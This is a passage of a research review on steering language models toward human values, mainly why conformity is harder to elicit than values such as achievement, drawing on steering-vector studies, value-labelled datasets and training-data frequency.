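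The remainder of the prompted vector is similar for all ten values, so it probably reflects a general tendency to follow instructions. Adding it also made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation more closely. If it affects every value equally, it cannot explain why a prompt works better for achievement than for conformity. The cause would have to lie in the part specific to each value.

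One possible explanation is that prompted vectors rely on keywords. Replies steered towards achievement with the prompted vector often contained the words "achievement", "growth" and "goals", while the unprompted vector led to "work", "project" and "high". Han and colleagues also scored how widely each vector spreads its influence over the vocabulary, and found 0.31 for unprompted vectors and 0.14 for prompted ones. Describing the value through behaviour, without naming it, raised the prompted score only to 0.16, so the keywords don't come only from the value's name in the prompt.

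This pattern would favour values that have natural keywords, such as achievement, over conformity. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the word lists for achievement and security don't show how the conformity vector behaves.

#### Where conformity differs from the other values

Han and colleagues searched for the best layer for steering each value. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best layer for conformity was 14 for both kinds of vector, the same as for most other values. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 11 or 12, while the best layers for the other values ranged from 12 to 14. So these two models do not seem to represent conformity in an unusual place.

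In the much smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, the best layers for conformity were the first two, earlier than for any other value. Layers this early mostly deal with individual words, which could mean that the model has no richer representation of conformity to steer. The result could also be noise, since vectors had little effect on this model's questionnaire answers.

The labels behind the vectors were slightly less reliable for conformity. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of the conformity replies in a small check, compared with 98.3% for universalism. Only self-direction had a lower figure (85.0%). If a share e of each set of replies really belongs in the other set, and the mistakes are random, the resulting vector is

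(1 − 2e) × v

With e = 0.13, the vector keeps its direction and 74% of its length, and a somewhat higher α makes up for the lost length. Systematic mistakes, such as counting every courteous reply as conformity, are more serious because they change the vector's direction.

Steering with a vector therefore avoids the vague word "conformity", but someone still has to find replies that express restraint, which is hard to see in a text.

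### Twelve Chinese social values

In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked with twelve values that look more abstract than most of Schwartz's: four for the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four for the individual (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness). They describe such values as more abstract than AI safety principles, and harder to evaluate and align.

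The researchers took topics from news reports in the *People's Daily* and had a language model write dilemmas about them, each with one action that upholds a value and one that sacrifices it. Human checks left 14,400 dilemmas, which the researchers translated from Chinese into five other languages. The steering vector was again a difference of averages. They added it only at the layers where the two kinds of action were furthest apart, and only when the activations already pointed somewhat in the vector's direction. The second condition keeps the vector out of conversations unrelated to the value. This could be useful for context-dependent values, but it can't make a value relevant to a conversation where it doesn't already apply.

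Models rated how well each action upholding a value matched their own choice. The table shows the average ratings for the Chinese dilemmas, apparently converted to a scale with a maximum of 100.

| Model | Before steering | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 89.0 | +5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.5 | +4.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.6 | +19.9 |

Vectors can clearly strengthen agreement with values as broad as harmony and justice, at least on average. Mistral 7B's gain was large partly because it started low. If the scale ends at 100, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each closed about half the gap between their starting scores and 100. These fractions are rough, because one result for a competing method would put a model above 100.

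The two Qwen models are a cleaner comparison because their default levels were almost the same. The smaller, newer one still gained more than twice as much, so the default level does not determine how far a model moves. The averages over twelve values cannot show whether the more abstract values moved less. The task was also easier than writing a reply, since the dilemmas already described the actions.

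### Steering one value moves its neighbours

When Hyland and colleagues gave a model a conformist persona, its questionnaire answers also shifted towards neighbouring values and away from opposite ones, as Schwartz's circle predicts. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used 20 narrower values and about 26,000 questions to test whether steering vectors have the same structure. Each question has one answer that expresses a value and one that is neutral towards it.

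They first compared the directions of the vectors with the circle. For two values that are k steps apart on it, the theoretical similarity is

cos(18° × k)

This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the way round and −1 for opposites. On the base version of Qwen3.5 9B, ordinary difference-of-averages vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with these figures, and the best method reached 0.51. The circle is therefore visible in the model but accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank.

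Vectors trained directly to make the model pick the right answers raised the target value about as well, but showed no significant match with the circle. The match was also weaker after the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, falling from 0.46 to 0.24 for ordinary difference-of-averages vectors.

Abootorabi and colleagues then steered towards each value and measured how often the model picked answers expressing each of the other 19. Methods whose vectors matched the circle tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. The directly trained vectors had less predictable side effects. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that steering a behaviour such as politeness might, for example, amplify conformity or suppress honesty.

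Spillover makes it harder to judge how well a value responds, because a value can rise without responding specifically to its own vector. A better measure would be

specific effect = gain from the value's own vector − average gain from the other values' vectors

Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment lacks this comparison. Abootorabi and colleagues have the data for it, but they were studying the relations between pairs of values, so they subtracted each value's average gain, which removed the differences in how easily values move. A ranking from their data would be imprecise because they held back only about 20 test questions per value, so a single different answer changes a value's result by about five percentage points.

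## Are the hard values rare in training data?

Some values might be harder to elicit because they seldom appear in the model's training data. The data may contain few mentions of the value by name, or few examples of people acting on it.

A model could have seen an enormous number of conforming acts in its training data, but very few that are labelled as conformity. Drivers stop at red lights all day, but hardly anyone writes about it, and those who do almost never call it "conformity". Polite phrases such as "sorry to bother you" are far more common in text, but their writers don't name the value behind them either.

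If the word "conformity" is rare in training data but examples of it are common, the model should conform a good deal by default, respond weakly to the word and respond well to a description of it. If the examples are rare too, the model should conform little by default, and a description should help little.

A rare name seems to explain Abbo and Belpaeme's results better, since a neutral reply raised conformity more than naming it did. But rare names don't explain the order of the other values. "Power" is a much more common word than "universalism", yet the prompt closed almost the same share of headroom for both. Kim and colleagues' prompts gave a definition instead of the name, and conformity still hardly changed.

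Counting words can also mislead. "Conformity" is a standard term in documents certifying that a product meets technical requirements, and a model learns nothing about obeying one's parents from these.

### Labels in three collections of text

Text datasets labelled by value give a rough idea of how often people write about each value. In ValueNet, benevolence has the most scenarios, so Qiu and colleagues released a second version with fewer benevolence scenarios to balance the dataset. A classifier trained on that version recognised benevolence less accurately. The number of examples can therefore affect how well a model recognises a value, at least when it learns from a few thousand sentences. The same may not hold for eliciting values from large language models, because they learn from far more text and eliciting a value is a different task from recognising one.

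In the Touché23 arguments, the most frequent of the 54 specific values are being just (24% of arguments), having a stable society (19%) and having a safe country (18%). The five that belong to conformity vary widely:

| Specific value | Half of conformity | Share of arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Being compliant | Rules | 12.6% |
| Behaving properly | Rules | 11.3% |
| Being self-disciplined | Rules | 2.6% |
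| Being polite | Interpersonal | 2.7% |
| Honouring elders | Interpersonal | 0.9% |

So rule-following is fairly common in these arguments, but the interpersonal half of conformity is rare. The figure for politeness misses the many people who argue politely, because such labels record only what people argue for, and people seldom argue for politeness in a public debate.

The third collection, ValuePrism, comes from *Value Kaleidoscope* by Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023). They took 31,000 situations that people had typed into a public demo of a moral-judgement program and had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties relevant to each.

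| Type | Total | Different labels | Average uses of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 23 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 11 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 6 |

GPT-4 generated its own labels, so the collection has no direct count for each Schwartz value. Conformity is spread across labels such as "Respect for the law" and "Duty to obey the law", as one would expect if the behaviour is common but rarely called "conformity".

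Ten randomly chosen situations that Sorensen and colleagues published also suggest that people bring up rules mostly when someone breaks them. Obeying the law is a consideration in four of the ten. Three of those involve breaking it, by speeding to a hospital, robbing someone for food or taking money from a corrupt company, and the fourth involves keeping it, by declaring one's full income to the tax office. Ten situations are too few to establish this pattern, but it is plausible, because breaking a rule makes a story more often than keeping one does.

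### Why these counts are only a proxy

The researchers selected all three sets of texts, so the counts partly reflect their choices. ValueNet's keyword search, for example, would probably miss a story about someone silently waiting their turn. Sorensen and colleagues cut toxic and sexual situations to 5% of their data.

How often a value appears in the Touché23 arguments can depend strongly on how the arguments were selected. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues took 80 of them from *New York Times* editorials about the coronavirus, vaccination and epidemics. Good health is a value in 27.5% of these, about twice its share in the largest source. The share for compliance ranges from zero in the editorials to 18% in an online consultation on the future of Europe.

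Values rank differently again in other kinds of text. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026) describes a collection of English news articles and political manifestos in which the rule-following half of conformity is among the three most frequent of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. Hedonism and humility are among the rarest, and about half the sentences express no value. The count for rule-following again includes sentences about broken rules.

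Writers can also mention a value mainly to attack it. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Borenstein and colleagues, who classified which values were present in Reddit posts and what stance the posts took towards them. Posts in forums such as r/Vegan and r/AbolishTheMonarchy were strongly negative towards conformity. Training on such posts would give a model plenty of examples that mention conformity, but many would teach it how to argue against conforming.

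Above all, these collections are tiny beside the text that produced the tested models, and nobody designed them to resemble it.

### A small test with the dialogues

Abbo and Belpaeme's data allow a rough test of the second form of the hypothesis. They used a detector to count how many of the 1,000 original dialogues showed each value before the model replied. If the hypothesis is right and everyday conversation in the training data has a similar mix of values, the values that are rare in these dialogues should respond least to instruction.

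The table compares those counts with the share of headroom closed. It also gives label counts from the Touché23 arguments, which Abootorabi and colleagues turned into test questions. They list how many questions they kept for each of 20 narrower values, and the table shows the totals for the ten broad values.

| Value | Dialogues showing it, of 1,000 | Touché23 questions | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|
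| Conformity | 249 | 1,991 | 17% |
| Tradition | 303 | 706 | 61% |
| Self-direction | 310 | 2,880 | 75% |
| Security | 321 | 5,227 | 74% |
| Benevolence | 373 | 3,261 | 48% |
| Hedonism | 408 | 285 | 71% |
| Achievement | 411 | 2,187 | 84% |
| Power | 453 | 1,571 | 63% |
| Stimulation | 531 | 418 | 44% |
| Universalism | 598 | 5,914 | 64% |

The rank correlation between the dialogue counts and headroom closed is about 0.13. With ten values, it would have to be about 0.65 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Self-direction is again a counterexample, since it is rare in the dialogues but easy to elicit. Stimulation is the second most common value but also the second hardest to elicit.

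The small positive correlation comes entirely from conformity. The correlation for the other nine values is about −0.20, so the hypothesis explains at most one value, and the rest show a weak trend opposite to its prediction.

The Touché23 counts fit the hypothesis slightly better, with a correlation of about 0.30, but that could still easily be chance. Conformity was the best example for the hypothesis, but it ranks in the middle of these counts, so it no longer supports it. Hedonism has the fewest questions, about a seventh as many as conformity, yet the prompt closed 71% of its headroom.

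The two sets of counts hardly agree with each other either (0.04). A value that is rare in one kind of text can be common in another, so neither column is a reliable guide to a model's training data.

The result looks different if "hard" means a low final level. The rank correlation between the dialogue counts and the share of results that show the value after the prompt is about 0.5. But the measurement itself produces some of that correlation, because the final level is measured on text that includes a turn from the original dialogue. Missed cases of conformity could also lower both its dialogue count and its final share.

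### When traits form during pretraining

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits through this stage: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They used OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developer released copies saved at many points during training. At 17 of these points, they tried to build a steering vector for each trait and measured how much it changed the model's replies.

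Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, though not equally for every trait. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely begun to work by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order to how prevalent and how simple each trait is, and describe evil as "shallow and ubiquitous online".

This is the closest evidence for a link between frequency and steerability, but it doesn't separate two possible causes. Humour is common online, so its late appearance better fits the paper's other explanation, that jokes require language skills the model was still acquiring. Conformity may also depend on such skills, since a model has to work out whose expectations apply before it can meet them.

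The figures also allow a rough check on how rare a value would have to be. If a trait makes up a share f of the training text, then after T tokens the model has seen an amount of it proportional to

f × T

The evil trait took 12 billion tokens to develop, and the whole training run was more than 5 trillion tokens, about 400 times as long. If the number of examples were all that mattered, a trait 400 times rarer than evil would still develop fully before the end of the run. The gaps are much smaller in the table above, where the most common value has about 2.4 times as many dialogues as the rarest and about 21 times as many Touché23 questions. Unless conformity is far rarer in training text than in these collections, trillions of tokens should contain enough examples of it.

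This calculation applies to steering vectors, and prompting may need more examples. The share of replies that showed a requested trait generally rose during pretraining, but it did not track the strength of the vectors. Vectors taken when the model still often failed to show the trait on request could steer as strongly as later ones. More text may therefore help a model follow instructions without making its vector for a trait more effective.

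### How later training changes the default

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers and then train it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) showed that the mix of examples at this stage can set how a model responds by default. They asked each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, at many points during this training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic.

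They fine-tuned copies of the same models on two popular datasets. In WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral. In Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, 67% were supportive. Fine-tuning shifted the models' answers in the same directions. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only one point and the supportive share by 15.

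In this study, how often a stance appeared in the data clearly shaped the model. However, the study measured what the models said by default. If a stance is common in the data, a model could be better at expressing it on request, or it could have less room to express it more. The stances also concern particular topics, whereas conformity and benevolence apply to nearly every topic.

The second stage of training changed little, despite using plenty of data. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in two standard datasets mostly took similar stances and differed in style. They then built 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing reply. With this clear contrast, one common training method shifted the models' stances substantially, but another still left them almost unchanged.

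Contrast may therefore matter as much as frequency. This could be especially true for conformity, because restraint seldom shows in a reply. Thousands of restrained replies might teach a model to be considerate without teaching it what "conformity" adds to being considerate. This explanation goes beyond what Bhatia and colleagues tested, but it fits Nie and colleagues' finding that training on conformity did not carry over to moral verdicts.

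Fine-tuning may also help explain why conformity is hard to lower. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied their vectors to the later versions of OLMo 3, they found that the first round of fine-tuning had weakened only the vector for impoliteness. They think this is because the example answers were written in a polite style. Since politeness is part of conformity, an abundance of polite examples, rather than a shortage, could keep a model's conformity score high even when the model is prompted to reject the value.

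### Counting values in an open corpus

No published study appears to have compared how often each value occurs in a model's pretraining data with how well the model responds to instructions about it. Bhatia and colleagues leave pretraining to future work. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied four traits, none of them a Schwartz value.

OLMo 3 would suit such a study because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes both the training text and saved copies of the model. Researchers could draw a million passages at random and record, for each value, whether the passage uses the name in the relevant sense, whether it shows someone acting on the value, and whether it presents the value favourably. The scale is realistic, since Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier project that ran a value classifier over 11.4 million Reddit comments.

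False alarms would be the main difficulty. If one passage in a thousand shows a value, a sample of a million passages contains about 1,000 real examples. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the other passages would add nearly 10,000 false alarms. For each value, people would have to check a sample of the flagged passages, and some of the unflagged ones to estimate how many examples the detector missed.

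The researchers would then measure how the model responds to each value's name and, separately, to a description without the name. Ten values are too few for this comparison, but with the 54 specific values from the Touché23 arguments, a correlation of about 0.27 would be unlikely to arise by chance. They should repeat the test on copies of the model saved earlier in training. If rarity is the obstacle, the model should begin responding to rare values later than to common ones, and the gap should then start to narrow.

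A correlation could still mislead. A value may be rare because it is hard to put into words. To test for causation, researchers could continue training copies of the model on different text, in equal amounts, and see which copy responds better to prompts for conformity.

| Added text | Result if the name is too rare | Result if examples are too rare |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that attach the word "conformity" to familiar acts | The model responds better to the name | The model responds a little better, because the passages also contain examples |
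| Stories of people following rules or holding back, without the word | Little change | The model responds better to a description |

A third copy should get the same amount of unrelated text, in case extra training alone improves the response. If neither kind of added text helps more than the unrelated text, rarity is probably not what makes conformity hard to elicit.
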